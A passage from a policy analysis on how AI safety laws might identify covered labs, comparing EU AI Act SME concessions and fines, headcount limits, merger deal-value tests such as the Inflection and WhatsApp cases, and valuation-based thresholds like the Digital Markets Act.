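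The new category keeps the old definition's "or" between the turnover and balance sheet limits, so a lab with no sales can hold any amount of money and still qualify if it meets the headcount limit. SSI could increase its staff almost fifteenfold and remain a small mid-cap. The rules on investors are also more generous. Private equity funds are added to the investors that can hold 25 per cent or more of a company without counting as its partners. Certain investment funds can hold a majority stake without making the companies linked, if the fund keeps separate accounts and plans to sell.

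The limits may rise further in other areas of EU law. In June 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a definition that covers firms with fewer than 1,000 staff and either up to €200 million in turnover or a balance sheet of up to €172 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*. The AI Act refers to the Commission's 2025 text, so the higher limits would not automatically apply under the Act.

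### What SMEs and small mid-caps get under the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, wrote both definitions into the AI Act and extended several SME concessions to small mid-caps. It aimed to avoid a sudden increase in a company's obligations when it outgrows SME status. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

Most of the concessions concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature in a product. A separate chapter of the act sets rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for those with "systemic risk". The table covers both groups.

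| Article of the AI Act | What a smaller company gets | Effect on the duties for a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | SMEs get support in training staff to understand AI | None |
| 11 | SMEs and small mid-caps can use a simplified form for technical documentation | None; covers high-risk systems |
| 17 | Quality management in proportion to the company's size, with the same level of protection | None; covers high-risk systems |
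| 57 | Priority access to any supervised testing scheme the EU's AI Office sets up | None |
| 62 | SMEs pay lower fees for official assessments | None; covers high-risk systems |
| 63 | Simplified quality management for SMEs without partner or linked enterprises | None; covers high-risk systems |
| 70, 95, 96 | Guidance and voluntary codes that consider smaller companies' needs | None |
| 99 | Lower maximum fines | None; model providers are fined under Article 101 |
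| 51, 52 | No concession in classifying or notifying a model | None |
| 53, 54, 55 | No concession in documentation, appointing an EU representative, testing, risk reduction, incident reports or security | None |
| 56 | Reporting commitments in codes of practice reflect a company's size and capacity | Some, for companies that sign the code |
| 101 | No lower cap on fines | None |

Several of these concessions have no practical effect yet, because the Omnibus postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 63 also excludes companies with linked enterprises from simplified quality management. If SSI runs its Tel Aviv office through a subsidiary, that subsidiary is a linked enterprise, so SSI could not use the simplified system even though it is an SME.

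The concession in Article 56 is the only one that could ease the duties on a powerful model. Under that article, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter provides for simplified compliance by SMEs and small mid-caps, such as an exemption from some reporting commitments. It also lets them ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. Mistral signed the code in 2025.

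A small lab that uses this concession may file fewer reports, but Article 55 still requires it to evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A voluntary code cannot remove these duties. The Omnibus left Article 55 unchanged, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

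The estimated training compute of Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is about 11 per cent above the 10^25 operations at which the act presumes systemic risk. If Inkling is over that line, the lab has all the duties in Article 55, even though it is probably an SME and far below the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and Mistral was also an SME at the time.

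SSI has none of these duties for now because it has not released a model. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A free release in the EU counts as reaching the market if it is part of a commercial activity, so SSI could not avoid the duties just by charging nothing.

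### Fines for a company with no turnover

The AI Act's fines are much more lenient for small firms. For most breaches, Article 99 sets two limits, a fixed sum and a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year. For a typical breach of the rules on high-risk systems, these are €15 million and 3 per cent. The maximum fine is the higher of the two for a large company and the lower of the two for an SME.

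For an SME with no turnover in the preceding year, the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover is zero, so a literal reading of Article 99 allows no fine. A court might reject that reading, because the act also requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Small mid-caps now get the lower maximum too, except for practices that the act bans outright.

Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, sets the maximum fine for every provider at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no exception for small companies. Three per cent of turnover reaches €15 million at a turnover of €500 million, so every company below that level faces the same maximum.

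The table compares the fines for three companies. It uses the estimate above for Thinking Machines Lab's 2026 turnover and assumes that the lab is still an SME.

| Company and year of fine | Turnover in the preceding year | Maximum fine for a typical high-risk breach (Article 99) | Maximum fine for a model breach (Article 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, 2027 | None known | €0, read literally | €15 million |
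| Thinking Machines Lab, 2027 | €60 million | €1.8 million | €15 million |
| Anthropic, 2026 | €4 billion | €120 million | €120 million |

For SSI, €15 million is about 0.2 per cent of the $7 billion to $8 billion it has reportedly raised, and about an eighth of the $140 million that a training run of 10^26 operations might cost. For Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection, it is a little under 1 per cent of the $2 billion each raised in 2025. Paying it would be unwelcome to the labs but would matter little to investors who have put in billions.

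Whether such a fine deters a lab depends partly on what compliance costs. If full compliance cost $10 million a year and a lab expected to pay the maximum fine of about $17 million whenever it was caught, it would save money by ignoring the rules unless its chance of being caught in a given year was above 58 per cent. That calculation leaves out damage to the lab's reputation and the Commission's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Withdrawal would hurt a company with European customers far more than one that earns nothing from its models.

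Daily penalties have a similar weakness. The Omnibus lets the AI Office impose them on companies that resist an investigation into an AI system built on their own model, up to 5 per cent of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the preceding year for each day of delay. A lab without sales has no turnover, so a penalty based on turnover would be zero. If "income" includes interest, a lab with $5 billion in the bank at 4 per cent would earn about $548,000 a day, and the maximum penalty would be about $27,000 a day.

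The EU's SME definition already includes a better basis for such fines, the balance sheet total. If Article 101 also allowed fines of up to 3 per cent of that total, a lab with $5 billion in assets would face a maximum of $150 million, close to Anthropic's maximum in the table. A lab could lower its maximum by spending cash on rented chips, but it would then have less money for its next model. Even without this change, the act's penalty is stronger than that of SB 53, which sets no fine for developers in its lower tier.

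### Headcount by itself

Headcount is the part of the SME definition that a lab cannot avoid by not selling anything. The Commission also lets national governments use headcount alone for some policies. The table compares staff numbers with training compute at five labs. The staff numbers are approximate and come from press reports or company statements.

| Lab and date | Staff | Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
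|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | 375 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Inflection AI, early 2024 | 70 | Inflection-2 | 10^25 |
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | 200 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Over 1,000 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below 10^26 |
| SSI, August 2026 | Over 50 | None released | Unknown |

A simple limit of 250 staff would have covered OpenAI when it released GPT-4, whereas OpenAI would not have met the revenue threshold in California's test until 2024. The staff limit would also have covered Anthropic in early 2025, when the revenue test would not have. But it would have missed Inflection, which used half of GPT-4's estimated compute with less than a fifth of OpenAI's staff, and DeepSeek, whose models caught up with much larger rivals on many tests. A large supermarket chain with no frontier model would be far over the limit. Headcount also does not necessarily rise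 with a lab's prospects, as the reported departures from Thinking Machines Lab during its fundraising suggest.

Headcount is a better guide to whether a company has enough people to comply. A lab with 50 researchers would notice if five of them had to work on risk reports, while a company of 1,000 might not. But a lab as well funded as SSI could hire a compliance team.

Payroll and tax records make headcount fairly easy for a government to verify, even at a secretive company. But the definition's counting rules leave some room for manipulation. It counts staff by the share of a full-time year they work, so someone who joins in October counts as a quarter of a person. It includes employees and owners who manage the business, but generally not a supplier's staff. A lab could therefore hire one company to label its data and another to run its chips without getting closer to the 250-person threshold.

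AI agents, which can write code and run experiments with little supervision, may weaken the measure further. The definition counts "persons", so an agent adds nothing to headcount however much work it does. If SSI's 50 people used agents for half of the lab's research, the lab would do as much work as 100 people without agents. If the agents' share rose to 80 per cent, it would do the work of 250 people, and at 95 per cent the work of 1,000, close to Anthropic's headcount in early 2025. Its own headcount would still be 50, below the 250-person limit.

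These figures are calculated as if people and agents were interchangeable, which they are not. Agents may do the routine work and leave the hard decisions to people, and a small lab would then gain less than the figures indicate. But a lab that replaces staff with agents would spend more on computing while its headcount stayed flat.

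## Deal value in merger law, a remedy for firms with little revenue

Competition authorities dealt with valuable companies that had little revenue long before AI legislators did. Most countries require companies to notify an authority before completing a large merger, and many define "large" by the companies' turnover. A dominant company could therefore buy a promising rival with few sales without review. Germany, Austria and India responded by adding a test based on the price of the deal. This test works well for companies with many users and little revenue. But when Germany's competition authority applied it to Microsoft's takeover of most of Inflection AI in 2024, the authority found that it could not review the deal because too few Germans used Inflection's chatbot.

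### WhatsApp, bought for nearly 1,900 times its sales

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in February 2014 for about $19 billion. WhatsApp had more than 450 million monthly users, but its worldwide revenue in 2013 was only $10.2 million. Under the main EU test, the European Commission reviews a merger if the companies have combined worldwide revenue above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. WhatsApp's worldwide revenue was about 3 per cent of the €250 million threshold.

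The Commission reviewed the purchase anyway, but only because national laws differ. Some countries, including Britain and Spain, consider market share as well as turnover, and three member states had the power to review this deal. EU law lets companies in that position ask the Commission for a single review, and Facebook did. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in October 2014. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the review about whether it could match users' accounts on the two services.

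Germany had no power to review Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, because WhatsApp's German turnover was too low. If Facebook had bought a similar company that fell below every national threshold, no authority in the EU would have had to approve the purchase.

### Tests based on the price

Germany and Austria added deal-value tests in 2017. In Germany, a merger normally needs approval if the companies have combined worldwide turnover above €500 million, one of them has more than €50 million in Germany, and another has more than €17.5 million there. The deal-value test replaces the last condition with two others, that the price exceeds €400 million and that the target company has substantial operations in Germany. A large buyer can meet the remaining turnover conditions by itself, so the test can cover a target with no turnover.

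German law counts everything of monetary value that the seller receives, plus any of the target's debts that the buyer takes on. If a buyer paid €250 million in cash and €100 million in shares for a lab and took on €80 million of its debt, the total of €430 million would exceed the threshold. Payments that depend on the target's later success count too, so the companies may have to estimate them.

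The condition on domestic operations is harder to apply. According to National Law Review's *German-Austrian Draft Guidance on Transaction Value Thresholds for Pre-Merger Notification* (2018), the German and Austrian authorities proposed looking at user numbers, the use of local assets and the location of the target's customers. Freshfields' *Revised guidance on the Austrian and German transaction value threshold* explains that the authorities later became more willing to consider indirect customers and data processing, which made the test more complex.

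India's test, which took effect in September 2024, covers deals worth more than ₹20 billion, a little over $200 million, if the target has substantial business operations in India. A digital service meets this condition if at least 10 per cent of its users worldwide are in India, so a free chatbot could meet it with no revenue. The deal's value includes connected transactions and some side agreements made within two years, which makes it harder to split a large payment into several small ones.

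The United States has used the size of the transaction as its main test since the 1970s. In 2026, a buyer generally had to notify the government if a deal would leave it with more than $133.9 million of another company's voting shares or assets. The companies must also be above a certain size, but only if the deal is worth $535.5 million or less. A target that does not manufacture anything can meet this size condition with $26.8 million in total assets, so a lab with that much cash would qualify before selling anything.

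| Law | Value of the deal | Size of the companies | Link to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 test as later amended | Over €400 million | Combined worldwide turnover over €500 million; one company over €50 million in Germany | Target has substantial operations in Germany |
| Germany, bill of August 2026 | Over €400 million | Combined worldwide turnover over €750 million; one company over €75 million in Germany | Target has substantial operations in Germany, or probably will |
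| Austria | Over €200 million | Combined worldwide turnover over €300 million; combined Austrian turnover over €15 million | Target has significant operations in Austria |
| India | Over ₹20 billion | No condition | Target has substantial business operations in India |
| United States, 2026 | Over $133.9 million | Condition applies only up to $535.5 million | No test of local users for an American target |

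### Microsoft and Inflection AI

Inflection was a good candidate for a deal-value test because it had trained a large model but had little revenue. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, including two of its three founders, and licensed its models. Inflection remained a separate company, so the deal did not look like a conventional takeover.

Microsoft argued in Britain that it had not carried out a merger. According to Noerr's *Acqui-hire* (2024), it said that the employees had chosen to resign and sign individual contracts with Microsoft, and that the other assets were merely "factors of production". Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) disagreed. It concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that it could review the deal, but that there was no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition because few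 people used Inflection's products.

The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but Inflection's turnover was too low to meet the EU thresholds. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case anyway, then withdrew their requests in September 2024 after a court ruling on such referrals.

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it found that the hiring, the financing and the rights to Inflection's technology together amounted to a takeover. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, described such deals as "transferring the competitive potential of a target company to the buyer".

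This reasoning affects how an authority measures the target's turnover. When a company buys only part of another business, German practice is to count that part's turnover. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) infers that the Bundeskartellamt counted all of Inflection's turnover, because the authority thought the employees and agreements made up the company's entire competitive potential. That turnover was still below the German thresholds.

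The price was above €400 million, so the case depended on Inflection's operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case after finding that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users in March 2024. According to LexBlog, for digital services the authority treats monthly active users as a suitable substitute for turnover. The deal-value test was designed for companies without sales, but it still required them to have users.

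The same condition had already prevented a review of an even younger lab. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had no widely used product. The Bundeskartellamt concluded in 2023 that Microsoft would have had to notify it of the investment if OpenAI had had substantial operations in Germany at the time. ChatGPT gained millions of German users too late to affect the 2019 deal.

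Other technology companies have since used the Inflection structure. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 for a licence to Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, and reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a similar deal with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025. American merger law generally requires notice when a company buys shares or assets, and a company that hires staff and takes a non-exclusive licence may be doing neither. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American agencies that review mergers, began looking into the Inflection deal in June 2024, according to Noerr.

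Britain also had trouble reviewing a direct investment in a low-revenue lab. In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority dropped its inquiry into Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply was too small. The deal would probably have met a test based on the size of the investment.

### Referral by member states, and Illumina's purchase of Grail

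For a few years the European Commission thought it could review acquisitions of firms with little revenue without a deal-value test. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states refer mergers below the EU thresholds to the Commission. From 2021 the Commission encouraged referrals even from countries that could not review the deal under their own laws. This would let it review almost any merger that affected trade within the EU and threatened competition, whatever the target's turnover.

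The first major case involved Illumina, an American maker of DNA-sequencing machines, which agreed in 2020 to buy Grail for about $7 billion. Grail was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in the EU. France referred the deal to the Commission, and five other countries joined the referral. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022, fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for completing the purchase before the review ended, and ordered it to sell Grail.

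On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should never have taken the case on Illumina's merger with Grail. TipRanks' *EU won't scrutinize Microsoft's acquihire of Inflection under EU merger rules* (2024) quotes the Commission's explanation that a member state cannot refer a merger that its own merger rules give it no power to review. The Commission then withdrew its decisions against Illumina, which had already separated from Grail.

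The ruling came 16 days before the Commission's deadline to decide whether to take the Inflection case, and all seven countries withdrew their requests. Martijn Snoep, head of the Dutch competition authority, complained that no authority could now assess such purchases and prevent market dominance. In a statement carried by PYMNTS's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, his authority asked for a new power to review such purchases.

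Countries can still refer a merger to the Commission if their own law lets them call it in, which means demanding a review of a deal below the usual thresholds. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission accepted the referral and approved the purchase that December. Nvidia nevertheless challenged the referral in court.

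Call-in powers would have covered Inflection more easily than a fixed threshold, because an authority does not have to define in advance which small companies are important. Mundt dislikes them because, he argued, companies should be able to predict whether they need approval. He preferred to improve the deal-value test. An AI regulator would face the same choice between a published threshold, which a lab can check for itself, and a power to designate labs individually.

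### What the German test has caught

The best evidence on how the deal-value test performs comes from Germany. The explanatory notes to a government bill to amend German competition law, the *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), estimate that about 30 mergers a year are reviewable only because of their value. Companies had notified an average of about 875 mergers a year since January 2021, so the test accounts for 3 to 4 per cent of notifications. Noerr put the total from 2017 to late 2024 at around 130, mainly in technology and pharmaceuticals. That averages about 17 a year, so either the number has risen or the two counts use different methods.

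Most of these deals seem harmless. The government proposed letting companies send a short notice first, after which the Bundeskartellamt would have two weeks to demand a full notification. The government expects 32 short notices a year and two full notifications. If that forecast is right, about 94 per cent of the deals that the test covers will not raise concerns serious enough for a full notification. Some of the deals that the authority does examine more closely may also prove harmless.

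Needless coverage costs little, though. The government estimates that a short notice takes 20 hours of staff time and €5,000 in legal fees, about €6,200 in total. An ordinary first review costs a company about €18,700 and an in-depth review about €240,000, excluding the authority's fees.

The government concluded that the deal-value test had broadly worked, and that turnover is only partly related to a merger's likely effect on competition. It also knew of no case in which the test had prevented founders from selling a start-up. That is weak evidence, because a buyer who drops a deal early may never tell anyone why. The government admitted that the domestic-operations condition had excluded important deals, citing Microsoft's deals with Inflection and OpenAI.

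Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already loosened that condition in June 2025, when it ruled on Meta's purchase of Kustomer, an American maker of customer-service software. According to the government, the court held that the condition excludes only targets with marginal operations in Germany. A target's customers do not have to be based there if its service has some other link to German markets, such as the use of German customers' data.

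The bill would also cover targets likely to have substantial operations in Germany in future, usually within two years. Mundt had also suggested lowering the price threshold to €300 million, but the bill leaves it at €400 million. The Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government, had proposed dropping the domestic-operations condition altogether. The Bundestag first debated the bill on 24 September 2026 and sent it to committee, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (2026).

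BDI's *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)* (2026), from Germany's main industry federation, warns that the change makes the law less predictable. CMS's *12th Amendment to the German Act against Restraints of Competition* (2026) asks when an expected activity is concrete enough to count. The Bundeskartellamt is due to publish new guidance by the end of July 2027, but applying the law will still require a forecast.

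The bill would probably help with Reflection AI, whose model Beam anyone in Germany can download. If Nvidia hired Reflection's staff and licensed its technology, as press reports suggested it might, the Bundeskartellamt could treat the deal as a takeover, as it did with Inflection. The price would almost certainly exceed €400 million, because Reflection was seeking a $25 billion valuation. German users would be hard to count, since people can run the model on their own machines without Reflection knowing, but the authority could also consider likely future use.

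SSI would be harder to cover. Its last reported valuation was about 70 times the price threshold, but it has released nothing and has no known users. The German government accepts that the further a product is from launch, the harder it is to foresee its effects on the market. So if a large company bought SSI, Germany might be unable to review the purchase even under the new rule.

### What a safety law could borrow

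The price of a deal has an advantage over revenue because it reflects what a company may become. The German government argues that a price above €400 million for a company with low turnover can be a strong sign of future disruption. The price is also fairly hard to fake, because the owners want it high and the buyer wants it low, whereas a lab can stay below a revenue threshold by delaying when it starts selling products.

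But a buyer pays for expected profit, which may have nothing to do with how dangerous a company's product is. Facebook paid $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging service that could not help anyone build a weapon. A safety law based on deal value alone would cover many companies like it, so the law would also need a compute condition, like the one in SB 53.

The larger difficulty is that merger law applies to a deal, which has a date. In most systems the companies must wait for approval before completing it, so the authority can get the information it needs while it still has some power over the outcome. A lab that is training a model may go years without a buyer or a price, and SSI could build a dangerous model without ever selling itself. A funding round does provide a price and a date, although investors may buy only a small part of the company.

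Merger authorities sometimes receive information about funding rounds too. If Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment gave it more than 10 per cent of SSI's voting shares, Nvidia would normally have had to notify the American government, because the exemption for passive investors does not cover larger stakes. Federal officials could then know the price of the stake, which is not public, but merger filings are confidential, so California could not simply look it up to decide which labs to regulate.

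A safety law has the least reason to copy the domestic-operations condition of these tests. The condition exists because a merger affects competition in a particular market, so Germany has little reason to review a deal that affects only customers in Brazil. But a stolen model or an engineered pathogen can harm people in a country where the lab has no users. A legislature still needs some basis for its authority over the lab, which could be the location of the lab's offices, staff or computers. SSI's office in Palo Alto, for example, would be enough of a link to California even if SSI had no customers there.

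Germany's proposed short notice would be easier to adapt. A safety law could require a brief filing from every lab that meets a broad financial test, then give the regulator two weeks to decide whether the lab should have heavier duties. If each of the 29 young research labs that The Economist counted filed once a year at the German cost of about €6,200, the total would be about €180,000 a year. A useful notice about AI research might take much longer to write than a merger notice, but even at ten times the cost, the annual total would be less than 0.01 per cent of the $23 billion those labs had raised.

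The Inflection decisions also suggest a way to keep a lab's duties from lapsing when its staff move to another company. SB 53 combines the revenue of companies under common control, but a company that hires a lab's researchers and licenses its models may never control the lab itself. European authorities looked beyond the contracts to who had ended up with the people and technology. If a safety law did the same, the lab's duties could pass with its model to the hiring company, which would usually have far more revenue than the lab.

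## Valuation in market-capitalisation tests and private funding rounds

Whenever a lab sells shares, the price implies a value for the whole company, and a legislature could use that valuation instead of revenue to decide which labs a safety law covers. The EU already uses market value this way for large online platforms. A valuation test would usually identify AI labs earlier than a revenue test. But a private lab's valuation depends on a few negotiated sales, and it can change enormously while the lab's models stay the same.

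### What the number measures

A valuation is the price of one share in the latest sale multiplied by the total number of shares. In July 2025, Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion by selling new shares that made up one sixth of the company, which gave it a post-money valuation of $12 billion. Nobody paid the other $10 billion, which is what the earlier owners' shares would fetch if they all sold at the same price.

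An investor who paid $120 million for 1 per cent of the company would produce the same $12 billion valuation. But $120 million might not pay for a single training run of 10^26 operations, which could cost about $140 million. A valuation is therefore a poor guide to what a lab can afford.

For a company on a stock exchange, the equivalent figure is its market capitalisation, which changes with every trade.

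### Market value in the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose online services other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 3, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway, and hold a lasting position or be likely to hold one soon. These requirements are vague, so the act presumes that a company meets them if it passes certain numerical thresholds:

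- For impact, the company must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- For the gateway, the service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- For a lasting position, it must have had that many users in each of the last three years.

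The act's preamble explains why market value is an alternative to turnover. According to Prighter's *Recital 17*, high turnover shows a company already makes money from its users, while a high market value relative to the same number of users shows it could do so soon. Market value can also reflect a company's expected future position "despite a potentially relatively low current turnover". A company that investors value highly can raise money easily and buy its rivals.

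A company that meets the thresholds can argue that, exceptionally, it does not meet the underlying requirements. The Commission can reject this argument without a full investigation unless the argument "manifestly" calls the presumptions into question. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after investigating its size, users and other features.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, met the size condition for gatekeepers only because of its market value. When the Commission designated it in September 2023, its EU turnover had been below €7.5 billion in each of the three preceding years, but its worldwide value exceeded €75 billion. Market value alone could not have made it a gatekeeper, because designation also required a minimum number of users. TikTok had 125 million in the EU, nearly three times that minimum.

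ByteDance challenged the decision, arguing that its value came mainly from its business in China. The General Court (2024), the EU's second-highest court, replied that the company could use value created anywhere in the world to strengthen its position in Europe. The court found that the Commission had made one legal error, which was to dismiss ByteDance's low turnover as irrelevant. A company may use low turnover, together with other evidence, to argue that its market value overstates its importance in Europe, but ByteDance's other evidence was too weak to change the result.

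ByteDance appealed. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyers argued that a law meant for large, entrenched companies was also covering fast-growing challengers, according to Courthouse News. The Commission answered that it had to act before such companies became untouchable. In October an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended that the court dismiss the appeal, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases.

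The ByteDance case is useful for AI law because ByteDance is a private company. The act calls for an "equivalent fair market value" where there is no stock-market price, so the Commission had to estimate one. ByteDance did not dispute the estimate, so the court never had to decide how the Commission should value a private company. That question would be much harder to avoid for a company close to the threshold.

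### What investors saw before customers did

None of the three low-revenue labs is valued near the Digital Markets Act's threshold of €75 billion (about $86 billion). A safety law would need a lower threshold, and would use training compute where the Act uses the number of users. The table applies an illustrative threshold of $10 billion to companies at different dates. Most of the valuations come from press reports.

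| Company and date | Valuation | At or above $10 billion? | Models at the time or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2023 | About $29 billion, in talks | Yes | GPT-4, two months later |
| Inflection AI, June 2023 | About $4 billion | No | Inflection-2, five months later |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | None | No | DeepSeek-V3, already released |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Yes | Claude Opus 4, two months later |
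| Safe Superintelligence (SSI), early 2025 | $30 billion to $32 billion | Yes | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab, July 2025 | $12 billion | Yes | Inkling, a year later |
| Sierra, September 2025 | $10 billion | Yes | No frontier model known |
| Reflection AI, 2025 | $8 billion | No | Beam, in October 2026 |

The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic are the best argument for a valuation test. When OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, neither lab would have met California's revenue test, which uses the previous year's sales, but investors already expected both to become very important. In January 2023, OpenAI was discussing a valuation nearly a thousand times its expected 2022 revenue. Revenue could not have shown these expectations, because it records what customers have already bought. SSI is an even clearer case because it has no known revenue.

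The other rows show both kinds of error. Sierra would have met the threshold, although it sells customer-service agents that rely mainly on other developers' models and there is little reason for a law against catastrophic risk to cover it. Reflection trains its own models but would have been below the threshold. Adding a compute condition would exclude Sierra and other highly valued companies that build products on someone else's model, but Reflection would still be too small to be covered.

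A hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab, so DeepSeek had no outside investors and no share price from which to calculate a valuation. A law could count the value of the whole group, as the Digital Markets Act does, but the hedge fund was also private, and the money it managed belonged largely to its clients. A regulator would have had to estimate DeepSeek's value, and could easily have guessed too low before the lab became famous.

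Google DeepMind has no valuation of its own either, because it is part of Alphabet. A test that counts the whole group can use Alphabet's market capitalisation, since its shares are publicly traded. But Alphabet's revenue is also far above $500 million, so SB 53's affiliate rule already gives the same result without a valuation.

### How a few investors set the price

Thousands of people trade a listed company's shares every day, while a private lab may sell shares once a year to a small group. If Thinking Machines Lab raises $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, the new investors will get about 11 per cent of the company, and the price they pay will set the stated value of the other 89 per cent.

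A private lab's valuation doesn't change between funding rounds, whatever the lab does. By December 2026, SSI's last known valuation was almost two years old, because neither SSI nor Nvidia had disclosed the price of Nvidia's stake. Nvidia also invested in Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026. The lab called the investment "significant" but gave no amount or valuation (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026).

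Dina reported that Nvidia might provide about half of the new round. Nvidia has a reason to pay more than an ordinary investor would, because the lab has agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had put the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. That is more than the lab would be worth after the round.

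Suppose a chipmaker pays $2.5 billion for shares in a lab, the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's products, and 60 per cent of those sales is profit. The chipmaker gets $1.5 billion back, so the shares cost it a net $1 billion. It could accept a much higher price per share than a pension fund would, unless it could have sold the same chips to someone else. Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria, Nvidia, AMD & the Broader Market* describes investors' growing worry about such circular financing and reports similar accusations against AMD. These came from a short-seller, which profits if AMD's share price falls, and AMD said they misrepresented its business.

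Special share terms can also inflate a valuation. Investors in start-ups usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that the founders' and employees' common shares lack. Suppose the investor who paid $2 billion for one sixth of a company has the right to get that money back first in any sale. If the company later sells for only $3 billion, the investor takes $2 billion and everyone else shares the remaining $1 billion. Without that right, the investor's sixth would have been worth $500 million. The investor's shares are therefore worth more than the others, but the usual calculation multiplies their price by the total number of shares.

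Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, compared reported valuations with estimated fair value for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of shares from legal filings and used a financial model to estimate what each class was worth. The reported valuations were on average 48 per cent above the estimated fair value, and 14 were more than double it.

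Gornall and Strebulaev found that some companies had given their newest investors especially generous terms. Thirty per cent put those investors ahead of all others for repayment, 24 per cent let them block a stock-market listing at a low price, and 15 per cent guaranteed them a return if the company listed. After the adjustment, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion, so a legislature that had set its threshold at that figure would have covered nearly twice as many companies as it intended.

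Square, a payments company, gave such a guarantee in 2014, when it raised money at a valuation of $6 billion. It went public the next year at a valuation of $2.66 billion, excluding the money raised in the offering, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

If the average overstatement applied to Thinking Machines Lab, its $12 billion valuation would fall to about $8.1 billion, below the threshold in the table. This figure is only illustrative, because the study predates the AI boom, share terms vary between companies, and its fair-value estimates depend on the model's assumptions. But an error of this size matters much more for a legal threshold than for an investor who knows the terms.

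### Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion, $50 billion and $40 billion

In late 2025, a few months after the $12 billion round, Thinking Machines Lab was seeking a valuation of about $50 billion, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*. No round closed at that price. The lab's only product was Tinker, which then customised other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama, and the lab had not released a model of its own.

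By September 2026 the lab had released Inkling and reportedly had a run rate above $100 million. The pre-money valuation under discussion was about $40 billion, a fifth less than the lab had sought the year before. If investors had accepted the earlier price, a $45 billion threshold could have covered the lab when it had no model and stopped covering it after it had built one.

The price may have fallen for good reasons. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in 2025, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Investors might reasonably have thought that the lab's future models would be worse without them, and a regulator might have agreed. But the departures cannot explain why even the lower price was more than three times that of the last completed round. Hopes for the entire industry also affect every lab's price. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion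 in the autumn of 2026 and settled for $1.25 trillion, as *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports, after investors had become less enthusiastic about AI companies in general. The capability of OpenAI's models had not fallen by the same proportion.

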